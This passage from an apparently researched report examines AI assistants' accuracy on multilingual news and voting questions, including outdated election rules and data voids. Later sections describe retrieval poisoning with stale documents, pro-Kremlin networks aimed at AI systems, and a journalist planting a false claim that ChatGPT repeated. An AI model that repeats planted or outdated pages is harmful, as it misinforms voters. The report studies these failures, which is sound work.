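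Average accuracy in the other four languages was within 2.4 points of English, so not every language other than English had a large drop in accuracy in this test. The number of speakers can't explain the gap either, because Hindi has far more speakers than Turkish.

The results in the other languages also show that citing English pages doesn't necessarily make answers much worse. In answers to Russian questions, English Wikipedia and the *Guardian* together received 5.4% of citations, compared with 2.2% for RBC, the most prominent Russian-language outlet cited, yet the models still averaged 89.9%. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, reports that English Wikipedia was among the three most-cited sites for all six services. English pages cause errors only when their details differ from those in the local report.

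Such differences also caused errors in French. Grok 4 answered a French question about a Senegalese woman's land grant in Florida using only English-language sources, and gave the grant's size as 141 hectares instead of 2.02. Source divergence accounted for 39.5% of the errors in French and 38.5% of those in Hindi. Because the models made far more errors in Hindi, these shares amount to roughly 90 cases in French and 170 in Hindi.

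The multiple-choice format may have masked problems in other languages. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options for one day's questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell by 32 points in Arabic, about twice its average drop. The result comes from only 25 questions, but it is a reason not to assume that models answer reliably in Arabic.

Suzgun and colleagues list four possible reasons why assistants turn to English sources. English outlets may have covered the events more, the models' training may favour English, search engines may rank English pages higher, or the models may write queries that favour English sources. The researchers could not separate these causes because the companies don't give outsiders access to their search systems.

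### English and Spanish answers about voting

AI answers can also be less accurate than in English when a language has hundreds of millions of speakers and plenty of online material. In the ISD test of June 2026, 71% of English answers to ordinary voting questions were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of Spanish ones. GPT-5.5's score fell from 89% in English to 82% in Spanish, while Muse Spark's fell from 61% to 38%. The choice of model mattered more than the language, since GPT-5.5 did better in Spanish than four of the other models did in English.

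De la Fuente and colleagues attribute about 64% of the drop from English to Spanish to incomplete answers. These rose from 16% of answers in English to about 27% in Spanish, while outdated or wrong answers rose from 12% to 18%. A typical incomplete answer in Spanish got the main rule right but left out a deadline, an exception or an accepted form of identification. On whether people can vote by mail in a given state, 77% of English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 42% of Spanish ones.

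The models cited a similar mix of government, non-profit and commercial sources in both languages, and the Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones or longer. This suggests that the models often found suitable pages but included less of the important detail in Spanish. But they may have read different pages in each language despite the similar mix of sources, and they may also have searched less often in Spanish.

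Differences in scoring or wording could have created part of the gap. To check the scoring, analysts compared 300 answers from the questions where the English and Spanish scores differed most. The wording did not always match. The English version of the Michigan question about voting by mail also asked whether voters must request a ballot before every election, but the Spanish version did not. A few such mismatches are unlikely to explain a gap that appeared in all six models.

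The gap also varied by state. In Minnesota, accuracy fell from 77% in English to 50% in Spanish. De la Fuente and colleagues found no strong link between how complete the Spanish answers were and the share of a state's population that speaks Spanish.

### Separating search from reading

Researchers can separate search problems from reading problems by putting the same facts into several languages. In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) took a fixed collection of English documents and used GPT-5.4 to translate the supporting evidence into 11 languages, including Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. The questions stayed in English, and the documents needed to answer each one were all in a single language. The translations contained the same facts, so a shortage of pages could not explain the differences between languages.

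The researchers then either made the models search for the documents or gave them the right ones directly. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, they broke down the results by language:

| Language of the documents | Correct when the model had to search | Correct when given the documents |
|---|---|---|
| English | 42.9% | 92.9% |
| Seven widely used languages, such as Spanish and Chinese | 18.4% | 89.7% |
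| Four African languages | 10.9% | 87.3% |

The model scored 32 points lower in the African languages than in English when it had to search, but less than 6 points lower when it received the documents. In Yoruba, it answered 7.2% of the questions correctly with search and 94.2% with the documents. Most of the gap therefore came from difficulty finding the evidence. The amount of text available in a language was not the only factor, because the model scored 17.4% with Swahili documents and 4.3% with Japanese ones. The scores for single languages are rough because each language had only about 70 questions, and the questions differed between languages.

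Keyword search did especially badly, because English search words rarely appear in documents in other languages. With BM25, a keyword search method, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest model in the test, scored 45.1% on the original English documents and 17.5% on the translated ones. With the best embedding system, it scored 64.7% on the originals and 42.3% on the translations.

More searching helped only a little. At its highest effort setting, GPT-OSS-20B made about 29 searches per question and answered 15.2% correctly with translated documents. It scored the same with the English originals at its lowest setting, with about two searches per question.

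In this test, English questions had to match documents in other languages. A Hindi speaker asking about a Hindi article has an advantage because the question and the best page are in the same language. But the Hindi result suggests that a shared language is not enough if the search engine doesn't index the page or ranks an English one above it.

Search tools can be weaker in smaller languages even when the question and the documents are in the same language. *AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested embedding models on health information that people had translated from English into ten African languages. On a ranking score where 1 is perfect, AfriE5-Large-instruct scored 0.298 in English and averaged 0.222 in the African languages. For Qwen3-Embedding-4B, the figures were 0.184 and 0.100. Both models also scored low in English, so part of the difficulty lay in the task itself.

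Some models also read other languages much less well than English. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) gave models the correct evidence and asked them to check claims. A Llama model was right about 80% of the time in English but only 17.9% in Romanian. Machine translation into English raised the Romanian score to 50.5%. Since the model already had the evidence, better search could not have closed this gap.

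More training in a language can help. *LoWAgent* (2026) tested AI agents on websites in different languages and found large gaps between English and languages with little training data, especially for open models. Training open models on a small set of the tasks improved them more in those languages than in English.

### Whether translating the query helps

An assistant can translate a question into English before it searches. Park, Kim and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia with questions in several languages (*Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*, 2026). They scored each answer by the share of the correct answer's three-character sequences that it contained. With the model Qwen3-235B, translation raised the score for Thai questions from 40.7 to 60.5 but lowered the score for German ones from 63.8 to 60.7.

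Translation helped largely because the answers were in English. English Wikipedia had the supporting page for 73% of the questions, while none of the other six editions had it for more than 1.4%. But among questions tied to a particular region or culture, the local-language edition had the needed page for 7–25%, depending on the language. If a village council posts its candidates only in Hindi, an English query may miss the only useful page.

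In *BabelArena* (2026), an AI agent shopping in Telugu, a language of southern India, needed 158 searches to complete a task that took five in English, and 126 of the 158 found nothing. The shop's search tool matched words literally, and the agent began with English phrases that returned no results.

Studies conflict on which languages search systems favour. *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems* (2025) found that these systems favoured documents in languages with the most training data, such as English. Park and colleagues, two of whom wrote that paper, then adjusted the scores for the number of documents in each language and for where the answers were. This removed most of the English advantage, and they concluded that search systems favour documents in the language of the query.

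Their figures only partly support that conclusion. After the adjustment, documents in the query's language scored highest for four of eight languages: English, Chinese, Japanese and Portuguese. English documents still scored highest for French, Italian and Spanish queries, and Japanese documents scored slightly higher than Korean ones for Korean queries.

Park and colleagues got better results with a query that joins the original question to an English translation and adds local names and titles. Across the seven languages other than English, Qwen3-235B averaged 48.6 with the original question, 58.8 with the translation and 62.7 with the combined query. For a Spanish speaker in Alder County, the combined query would include the Spanish question and the official English name of the council district.

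Models can also make better use of a page in the user's language. *MLAIRE* (2026) found that replacing an English passage with an equivalent one in the language of the question consistently improved the answers. But *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) found that models sometimes cite a less relevant document because it matches the language of the question. An assistant answering in Spanish might therefore rely on an old Spanish leaflet when the clerk's current list is in English.

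This preference may also point to a cause of the Hindi errors. If models tend to cite pages in the user's language, their use of English pages suggests that the search often didn't return the right Hindi page. The evidence is indirect because the two studies tested different systems.

### Places with little coverage

Some facts are hard for models in every language. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models without search on 100 questions about population and health statistics for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. In English, the models averaged 49–50% on the UK and US questions but 20% on the Nigerian ones. Asking about Nigeria in Yoruba lowered the score by another 9 points.

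The researchers repeated the Nigerian questions and asked for answers in English, to find out whether the models knew the facts but could not express them. The average score changed by less than 2 points in each language, so the models mostly didn't know the statistics. However, 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers came from one survey report, so the test covers a narrow set of facts. In a separate English test covering all 54 African countries, the best of the leading models answered 98% of the politics questions correctly but only 26% of the statistical ones.

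Even questions about places in a rich, English-speaking country can be hard for AI models. Afolabi and colleagues note that scores on *LocalBench*, the test on US counties, were under 15.5% for numerical questions, much lower than for the others.

There is less evidence about places without local news outlets. In the BBC test, retrieval failures in Hindi often involved village incidents, details of local administration or statements by people English-language media rarely cover. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that assistants may do worse on less visible civic matters than on elections, especially where local journalism is underfunded. Neither study compared places with and without a local news outlet, so neither shows how much difference an outlet makes.

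The effect probably depends on the question. If Alder County had no newspaper, the clerk would still publish the list of candidates, and there would be no outdated January article to mislead the assistant. But if a voter asked what Okafor has said about a planned road, the only source might be Okafor's own website, or there might be none. The assistant could then answer from a page about another candidate or a neighbouring county.

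Researchers could run a useful test by asking the same assistants about races in similar counties, some with a newspaper and some without. They would first need to check by hand whether each answer was online. Otherwise, they could not tell a missing page from one that the search failed to find.

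## Outdated rules and conflicting pages

Once an assistant has opened several pages, it has to decide which apply to the question. The pages may contradict each other or what the model learned in training. Two official pages can give different deadlines and both be accurate, because they cover different elections.

### Publication dates, effective dates and elections

To apply an election rule correctly, an assistant needs to know when the page was published, when the rule takes effect and which elections it covers. Search results often include the publication date, but the effective date and the elections covered are usually in the page's text, if they appear at all. A county notice from October about a local election in November is newer than a law from the year before, but it may not apply to the following summer's primary. A law that passes in February may not take effect until the following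 year.

Assistants confuse dates like these. In the BBC news test, Suzgun and colleagues found that some models mistook an article's publication date for the date of the event.

In their test of voting questions, de la Fuente and colleagues counted an answer as outdated if it presented a past election's arrangements or the old version of a recently changed law as current. About 6% of the English answers to ordinary questions were outdated, compared with 20% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's. DeepSeek referred to 2024 election dates 15 times, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 nine times.

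### Arizona's deadline for correcting a signature

Arizona's counties compare the signature on a postal ballot's envelope with the one in the voter's registration record. If the two don't match, the county rejects the ballot unless the voter confirms the signature within a few days after the election. In mid-June 2026, about five weeks before the state's primary, de la Fuente and colleagues asked six models how long voters have to do this. The correct answer was five calendar days. Every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the old rule of five business days.

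Each model answered once in English and once in Spanish, and seven of the 12 answers were outdated or wrong. At least three of the five models must therefore have given the old deadline in one language but not the other.

The old rule is still in the state's permanent statute. The Arizona Legislature's *16-550. Receipt of voter's ballot; cure period; tracking system* sets the deadline at the fifth business day after an election that includes a federal office, and the third business day after any other election. Section 22 of the Legislature's *House Bill 2785* (2024), on the last of the bill's 29 pages, temporarily sets the deadline at the fifth calendar day for elections in 2024, 2025 and 2026 that include a federal office. The section starts with "Notwithstanding section 16-550", so it overrides the statute without changing its wording. An assistant can therefore quote the statute word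 for word and still give the wrong deadline for those elections.

Other pages give conflicting deadlines for fixing ballot signature discrepancies. Gigafact's *Are voters allowed to fix ballot signature discrepancies after Election Day* (2022), a short fact-check from before the temporary law, gives five business days. A notice from the Maricopa County Recorder's Office (2025) gives three business days, which was correct for that November's local election. Votebeat's *Arizona primary to move up 2 weeks under bipartisan legislation* (2026) reports on a newer law that restores the five business days starting in 2027. The same law moved the 2026 primary from 4 August to 21 July. A voter bulletin from Maricopa County (2026) lists the exact deadline for the July primary.

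| Page | Deadline | Elections it covers | Correct for July 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigafact, 2022 | Five business days | Those before the temporary law | No |
| Arizona Legislature, permanent statute | Five business days | Federal elections, except in 2024–2026 | No |
| Arizona Legislature, House Bill 2785 | Five calendar days | Federal elections in 2024–2026 | Yes |
| Maricopa County Recorder's Office, 2025 | Three business days | Local election of November 2025 | No |
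| Votebeat, February 2026 | Five calendar days, then five business days | Up to 2026, then from 2027 | Yes, for the first deadline |
| Maricopa County, 2026 | 26 July, 5 p.m. | Primary of July 2026 | Yes |

Choosing the newest law would give the wrong answer here, because the 2026 law's deadline does not apply until 2027. The deadline that appears on the most pages could also be wrong, since pages from before and after the temporary law mention five business days.

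An assistant could have found the right answer in five steps:

1. Identify the election. In mid-June 2026 the next statewide election was the primary on 21 July, which included races for Congress.
2. Find the general rule. The statute gives five business days, which would be Tuesday 28 July.
3. Look for exceptions that cover 2026. Section 22 of the 2024 law changes the deadline to five calendar days.
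4. Check whether a later law changed the exception. The 2026 law does so only from 2027.
5. Count the days. The deadline is Sunday 26 July, which matches Maricopa County's bulletin.

The third step is the hardest because the statute's sentence about the deadline does not mention the exception. Starting from a county's calendar for that election would avoid most of this work. A voter who relied on the old rule could arrive on the Tuesday, two days too late to save the ballot.

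Even official summaries of the 2026 law seem to conflict. An Arizona House of Representatives summary gives seven days after a federal general election as the deadline for correcting signatures. A Senate fact sheet on the Arizona Legislature's website applies the seven-day limit to checking signatures on provisional ballots, which officials set aside until they confirm that the voter is eligible. The two documents may describe different versions of the bill, since Votebeat reports that the sponsor amended the correction period before the House passed the bill. An assistant that read only the House summary could give voters another wrong deadline.

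### Outdated rules in Pennsylvania and Minnesota

Each of the six models produced, in at least one language, a warning that Pennsylvania officials could reject a postal ballot solely because the voter had left the date off the envelope or written the wrong one. De la Fuente and colleagues point to a 2025 court ruling that such a mistake alone cannot disqualify a ballot. A model that uses only the statute could miss a ruling like this.

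Minnesota changed its law in 2024 to let any US citizen aged 18 or older witness an absentee ballot. Models often gave the old rule, which required the witness to be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary. Seven of the 12 answers about who can be a witness were outdated or wrong.

The Arizona error makes voters think they have more time than they do. The Minnesota error makes voting look harder than it is, so someone who doesn't know a registered voter or a notary might give up.

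### What shared errors suggest

De la Fuente and colleagues attribute Arizona's uniformly low scores to rules that are hard to find, and the wide range of scores in Ohio and North Carolina to differences in the models' ability. The six models come from different companies, so they are unlikely to make the same reasoning mistake independently, but they all depend on the same web. Even the best model fails when the right page is hard to find. Scores vary more when the page is easy to find, because strong models use it and weaker ones may not.

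The cost data fit the second part of this explanation. Among the five models with cost data, those that cost more per answer tended to give more complete answers. GPT-5.5 cost an average of $0.175 per answer and was accurate and complete 85.7% of the time across both languages. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.017 and reached 51.3%. Response time and the number of citations had no significant link to accuracy.

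But models can share an error for other reasons. They may all have learned the old rule in training, or the right page may be easy to find but hard to interpret. The researchers also reached five of the six models through a single service, OpenRouter, so those models may have used the same search tool. The correct Arizona rule could be found, since Votebeat had published it four months earlier and Gemini avoided the error. Giving every model the text of section 22 along with the question would help identify the cause, because a model that still answered "five business days" would have a problem with reading rather than search.

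### When a page contradicts the model's memory

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes conflicts between a text and the model's memory, between several texts, and within the memory itself. A conflict within memory shows up when a model answers the same question differently depending on the wording. A question about Arizona's deadline can involve all three. The model may have learned that the deadline is five business days, then find one page with that deadline and another with a different one. It may also answer differently when asked in Spanish.

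Models rely more on memory when a fact is well known. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), a Llama model read texts that contradicted its memory. It followed the text 84.6% of the time when its memory of the fact was weak and 53.8% when its memory was strong. All five models in the study showed this pattern. The paper also cites earlier research in which models that read several conflicting passages preferred the one that matched their memory.

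For an obscure council race, a model will probably follow whatever page it finds, whether or not the page is current. But if a statewide rule has changed, the model may remember the old rule and trust an outdated page that agrees with it.

*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) found that a model's answer could also change depending on how authoritative the prompt made the conflicting text seem. Authority is usually a good reason to trust a page, but in Arizona the official statute gave the wrong deadline for 2026.

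Suzgun and colleagues attribute 8.2% of all errors, and 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's, to models overriding their evidence. These errors amount to about 1% of all answers in the BBC test and 1.3% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers. In some cases, the model replaced a figure with a more standard one. For example, a BBC article gave the length of the India–Bangladesh border as 2,500 miles, while the standard figure is 4,096 km, or about 2,545 miles. The two figures matched different answer options, and the researchers accepted only the BBC's.

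These percentages include only wrong answers, so they don't show how often overriding evidence is a mistake. A model also overrides evidence when it correctly rejects an outdated page. Gemini 3 Pro did well overall, so its greater tendency to override evidence may sometimes have helped.

### Experiments with outdated documents

An outdated page can make a model give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise get right. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had changed: 100 in law, 87 in medicine, 70 in the policies of online platforms and 60 in software. Each case had one document that supported the current answer and one that supported the old answer. The researchers first asked the question without a document, then again with the outdated one, and calculated:

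poisoning rate = answers that became wrong with the outdated document / answers that were correct without it

In medicine, the outdated document alone overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the researchers also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Developers of search-based assistants may give similar instructions to stop models from relying on memory, and those instructions could make this problem worse.

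With that instruction, poisoning rates for four open models ranged from 17% to 91%, depending on the model and the subject. Software had the lowest rates and medicine the highest. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. A single outdated document also overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers. Models followed current documents in 97–100% of trials, so they could use the documents but often failed to detect when one no longer applied.

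The poisoning rate covers only questions that the model can answer correctly from memory. If a candidate filed last week, the model has no memory of the filing that would contradict an old list, so it may be even more likely to follow the list. But a real search usually returns several pages, and one of them may be current.

Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether dates help. For each of 50 rules with a known end date, they showed models the same old document and dated the question once while the rule was still valid and once after it had ended. A model that used the dates correctly would give the old answer for the first date and the new answer for the second. Dates alone changed the answers only a little.

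The large models did much better when the text gave the rule's end date. Qwen2.5-72B switched answers correctly in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 cases when the end date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller models improved less. So Arizona's statute page would probably mislead fewer assistants if it had a note such as "For federal elections in 2024, 2025 and 2026, the deadline is five calendar days."

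To check whether the large models were using the end date, the researchers took the internal activity linked to a question date when the rule was valid and copied it into a prompt where the rule had expired. The models shifted strongly towards the old answer. Copying the activity linked to the document's own date had almost no effect.

Removing outdated documents before the model reads them also helped, but less. A re-ranker that considered dates lowered poisoning by 4.6–10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate. It helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents up the ranking. Models also sometimes identified a document as outdated and followed it anyway.

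### How faithfully models report political text

In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) tested whether models accurately report what political parties stand for. They took party positions from official voter guides for the 2025 national elections in Germany and the Netherlands. In May and June 2026, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6 Flash passages about these positions and asked where a party stood on an issue.

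The researchers also altered the evidence in five ways. Three smaller language models judged whether each answer was faithful to the text, impartial and suitably certain. These are the average scores for Germany:

| Evidence | Score |
|---|---|
| Clear passage | 97% |
| Clear passage among four similar but irrelevant ones | Within 1 point of 97% |
| Passage with an opposing party's position in place of the real one | Within 1 point of 97% |
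| No relevant passage | 86% |
| Vague passage | 85% |
| Two conflicting passages | 80% |

Models scored highly on swapped positions by reporting the text they received, even though that text gave the party a position it does not hold. If the text came from a mistaken web page, the same behavior would misinform a voter.

When there was no relevant passage, GPT-5.4 always declined to give a position. Claude and Qwen usually acknowledged that the evidence was missing but sometimes answered from memory. Claude's answers from memory matched the party's real position 93% of the time, and Qwen's did 79% of the time. The training data probably included these positions because it ended close to the elections. It would be much less likely to include a county council candidate's view on a planned road.

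When passages were vague, the models often did not mention that the evidence was unclear. When passages about German parties conflicted, GPT-5.4 and Qwen frequently reported only the first one. That passage usually contained the party's real position, so the models may have been relying on either the order or what they had memorized. The pattern did not appear in the Dutch test. Claude mentioned both positions but did not fully explain either. For two newer parties, Germany's BSW and the Dutch BBB, models typically merged the conflicting passages into one position. Peters and colleagues suggest that models may be worse at detecting contradictions about parties they have little information on, which would also be a problem for answers about local candidates.

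Models also tended to soften the parties' language. In Germany, GPT-5.4 did this the most, and the softening was strongest for the far-right AfD. It weakened when the researchers removed the parties' names. But the judges disagreed more about softening than about other kinds of bias, and no person checked their scores.

Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Hallucinations*, looked at statements that models add to a news story. They gave four small, older models 21,727 US political articles from 2012 to 2022, with one question about each, and told them to use only the article. An automatic checker labelled 7.8% of the sentences in GPT-4o mini's answers as unsupported, compared with about 14% for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and 21.3% for DeepSeek 7B. The checker is only about 90% accurate, so the differences between the models are more reliable than the exact rates.

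These rates are much higher than in the BBC test, where models misread a correct source in only 0.4% of all answers. The BBC test used mostly newer models, and each of its multiple-choice questions asked for a single detail. An open answer can get that detail right and still add something the article doesn't support.

A second model classified 67.5% of the unsupported sentences as left-leaning. More of the articles came from left-leaning outlets than right-leaning ones, but the share was still 63.2% for articles from right-leaning outlets. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence that models add left-leaning content when they go beyond the text. The evidence is weak because the classifier made many mistakes and had to label every sentence as left or right. A classifier that tended to label neutral sentences as left-leaning would produce the same result.

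The three open models were less certain about their word choices when they wrote unsupported sentences. A measure based on this uncertainty and sentence length scored 0.78 at telling unsupported sentences from supported ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An assistant could use such a measure to decide which statements to check again or leave out. Outsiders could not apply it properly to GPT-4o mini because OpenAI's interface shows the probabilities of only the five most likely options for each word or word fragment.

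## Unreliable and machine-written sources

Besides outdated pages, search returns pages that were wrong from the start. A model that follows its sources closely will repeat their errors, whereas without search it might have responded that it lacked the information.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025, while the share of questions they did not answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard links both changes to web search, which led chatbots that used to mention their training cutoff or decline to comment to answer from whatever they found.

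The table adds the results from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). For the two August audits, the last column is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

| Audit | Repeated the claim | Did not answer | Corrected the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Corrections also rose between the two Augusts, from 51% to 65%, so the chatbots replaced some non-answers with right answers and others with wrong ones. The jump from 20% to 35% in a single month suggests that the results depend heavily on which claims NewsGuard tests. The audits compare different months, not the same chatbots with search on and off, so they can't show how much of the increase search caused.

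### Data voids

A data void is a topic with so few good pages that a poor one can rank first. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term in 2018. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) gives the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. Bing and Google reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but most of the first page came from weather, directory and property sites that automatically generate a page for every town in the country. Few people searched for the town, so the search engines also had little past user behaviour to learn from.

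Some voids go unnoticed until an event makes people search. Hardly anyone had searched for Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, people spreading a false claim that the gunman belonged to the left-wing antifa movement had influenced the first page of results. Searches about a county council race increase more slowly, but they can also rise from almost none to a peak before anyone has written much about the candidates.

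Local races create data voids partly because few outlets cover them. The official answer may also be online in a form that search engines can't index. Many election offices have a lookup tool that shows voters their ballot after they enter an address. A crawler that doesn't fill in the form can't reach the ballot, but it can easily index a website with an ordinary page for each county.

Suppose the search engine has not indexed the clerk's list in the fictional Alder County, and the top result is an automatically generated voter guide that names Brandt, Hale and Moss. The assistant copies the names correctly and cites the guide, so the citation supports the answer. But Moss isn't running, and the guide omits Okafor and Ruiz, errors the assistant could not have fixed by reading the guide more carefully.

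### Voter guides written with AI

The *Washington Post* found real cases like this when it asked chatbots for voter guides covering every US county. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT cited myvotega.com, which labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site listed the county in the wrong congressional district, and ChatGPT repeated the error. Kevin Cronin, who runs the site, told Schaul and Duncan that it was a small test version and he was surprised ChatGPT had cited it. He has since fixed the error.

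Theballotbrief.com, which is largely the work of AI tools, was among the websites that chatbots cited most often. A former executive at the video platform Rumble runs the site. Its founder, Ben Torres Ezrick, said that it draws on official government sources and that users can enter an address to get a more complete list of candidates.

A machine-written page can be accurate. A program that correctly copies the clerk's list every night would be more useful than a newspaper article from January. But AI lets one person publish pages about far more counties than they could check by hand, and a search engine may have no better pages to rank above them.

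The share of errors in the *Post*'s test that came from such sites is unclear. Schaul and Duncan write in one place that the sites were "often" the cause and in another that they explain "some" of the errors. Other errors probably had different causes. Amazon said that Alexa is designed to use established sources such as the Associated Press and Ballotpedia, not AI-generated databases. Yet Alexa listed Chuck Schumer's New York Senate seat as up for election in 2026, which it was not. Senate terms last six years, so the error did not come from a source missing a late change.

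### How one model's error becomes another's source

A website owner might ask a model to write a page about each county and publish the results, including a page that puts one county in the wrong district. A search engine then indexes that page, and an assistant built on a different model repeats the error and cites the page. Someone else may use that assistant to write another guide. The Burke County case documents the later steps, in which ChatGPT repeated the site's error, but does not show whether a model or a person made the original mistake.

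Each copy also makes the error look better supported. Suppose two pages each have a 10% chance of giving the wrong district. If their authors worked independently, the chance that both are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the second author copied the first, it is still 10%, and checking the second page adds nothing. When there is a probability c that the second page is a copy, the formula is:

chance that both are wrong = 0.1 × c + 0.01 × (1 − c)

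With c at 0.5, the chance is 5.5%, more than five times what an assistant would expect if it treated the pages as independent.

The error may also end up in the training data of later models. A single page about an obscure county would probably have little effect on them, since models learn facts poorly when few documents mention them. But a model that searches the web can repeat the error after finding only that page.

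### Deliberately planted falsehoods

Some people publish false pages hoping that AI systems will repeat them. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the network published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, although one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard inferred that the network was aimed more at search engines and AI systems than at human readers. About 40 of the sites are named after Ukrainian cities and regions, such as Kherson-News.ru.

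NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread, using three differently worded prompts for each. Of the 450 answers, 33.6% repeated the claim, 48.2% corrected it and 18.2% did neither. Fifty-six answers linked directly to false stories on the network's sites. When asked whether fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, as a staged video appeared to show, four of the ten chatbots said yes and cited the network.

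NewsGuard's 33.6% figure is not an error rate for ordinary questions, because a third of the prompts imitated someone deliberately trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions meant to get around the chatbots' safeguards. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the false claim with only a warning to be cautious.

A smaller academic test found much lower rates. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Britain and Switzerland on 22 April 2025, running each prompt four times in each country. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers linked to the Pravda network, and four of these used the links to support a falsehood. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to disinformation, but about a third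 presented the network's sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

All 34 links came from the ten prompts about narrow, obscure claims. The other three, about well-known falsehoods that major outlets had already debunked, produced none. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that a lack of good pages explains the links better than successful manipulation does.

But the two explanations are compatible. A false page is most likely to reach a model when few other pages cover the same topic, so a campaign that works only in data voids would produce the same pattern. The researchers acknowledge that people can create such voids on purpose. The choice of product also mattered, as almost all the links came from Copilot. It gave 104 of the answers, so nearly a third of its answers may have contained one of the links.

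In early 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain showed that planting a claim doesn't require a large network. He published an article on his low-traffic personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, including results from a supposed contest in South Dakota. Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* describes this as a successful hack of ChatGPT. The subject was an almost perfect data void because nobody else had a reason to write about it. A made-up claim about a county council candidate might also have no competing pages, while one about a president would have thousands.

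Fake local news sites are a more direct threat to regional elections. In July 2024, NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated false stories from John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, 32% of the time. The chatbots cited his fake local news sites as reliable sources. Such sites may be harder for voters or models to recognise as fake in places without a well-known local paper for comparison.

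### Chatbots compared with search results

Chatbots did well in a 2026 test that also covered ordinary search engines. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, a neutral one and one that assumed the story was true. In mid-July, they put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude.

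The chatbots rejected the false stories about three quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six pointed out the mistake. In another case, ChatGPT noted that the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

The chatbots also left false stories unchallenged less often than search engines did, even though the search engines were judged more leniently. A results page failed only if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood uncritically, while a chatbot had to choose between good and bad pages itself.

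The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. They rejected the false stories more than half of the time overall, but left them unchallenged more often than the ordinary links did. Google's AI Overviews rejected most of the stories, Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to reject most of those they covered, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on at most 14 summaries. NPR does not establish why summaries did worse. They may rely more on the first few results, whereas a chatbot can search again when something looks wrong.

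Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the supposed failures gave useful context and links. NPR found that some answers contained a warning, but not always where a reader would notice it. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation.

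Bad sources still seemed to affect at least one chatbot. State-aligned sites appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. The sites may have misled Claude, or both the sites and the errors may have been more common on stories with little good coverage.

The results don't show a clear improvement since 2025. NewsGuard's July 2025 audit also found that chatbots corrected false claims 75% of the time, although it tested more chatbots on different claims.

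### What models cite when voters ask questions

For ordinary questions about voting, the sources were mostly good. In the ISD test of June 2026, de la Fuente and colleagues counted 9,757 citations in answers to these questions. Government sites received 5,806 of them (60%), and civic non-profits received about another 25%. The researchers found no tendency to cite partisan sites and no evidence of successful manipulation of the models' training data. Citations are limited evidence about manipulation, since a model can repeat something it learned in training without citing the source.

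The mix of sources had no clear relationship with accuracy. The two best models differed sharply:

| Model | Citations | Share to government sites | Accurate and complete answers in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 867 | 95% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2,648 | 38% | 84% |

Meta's Muse Spark was the only model for which social media made up more than 1% of citations, and Instagram was its most-cited source outside government. But its answers that cited social media were wrong about as often as those that didn't.

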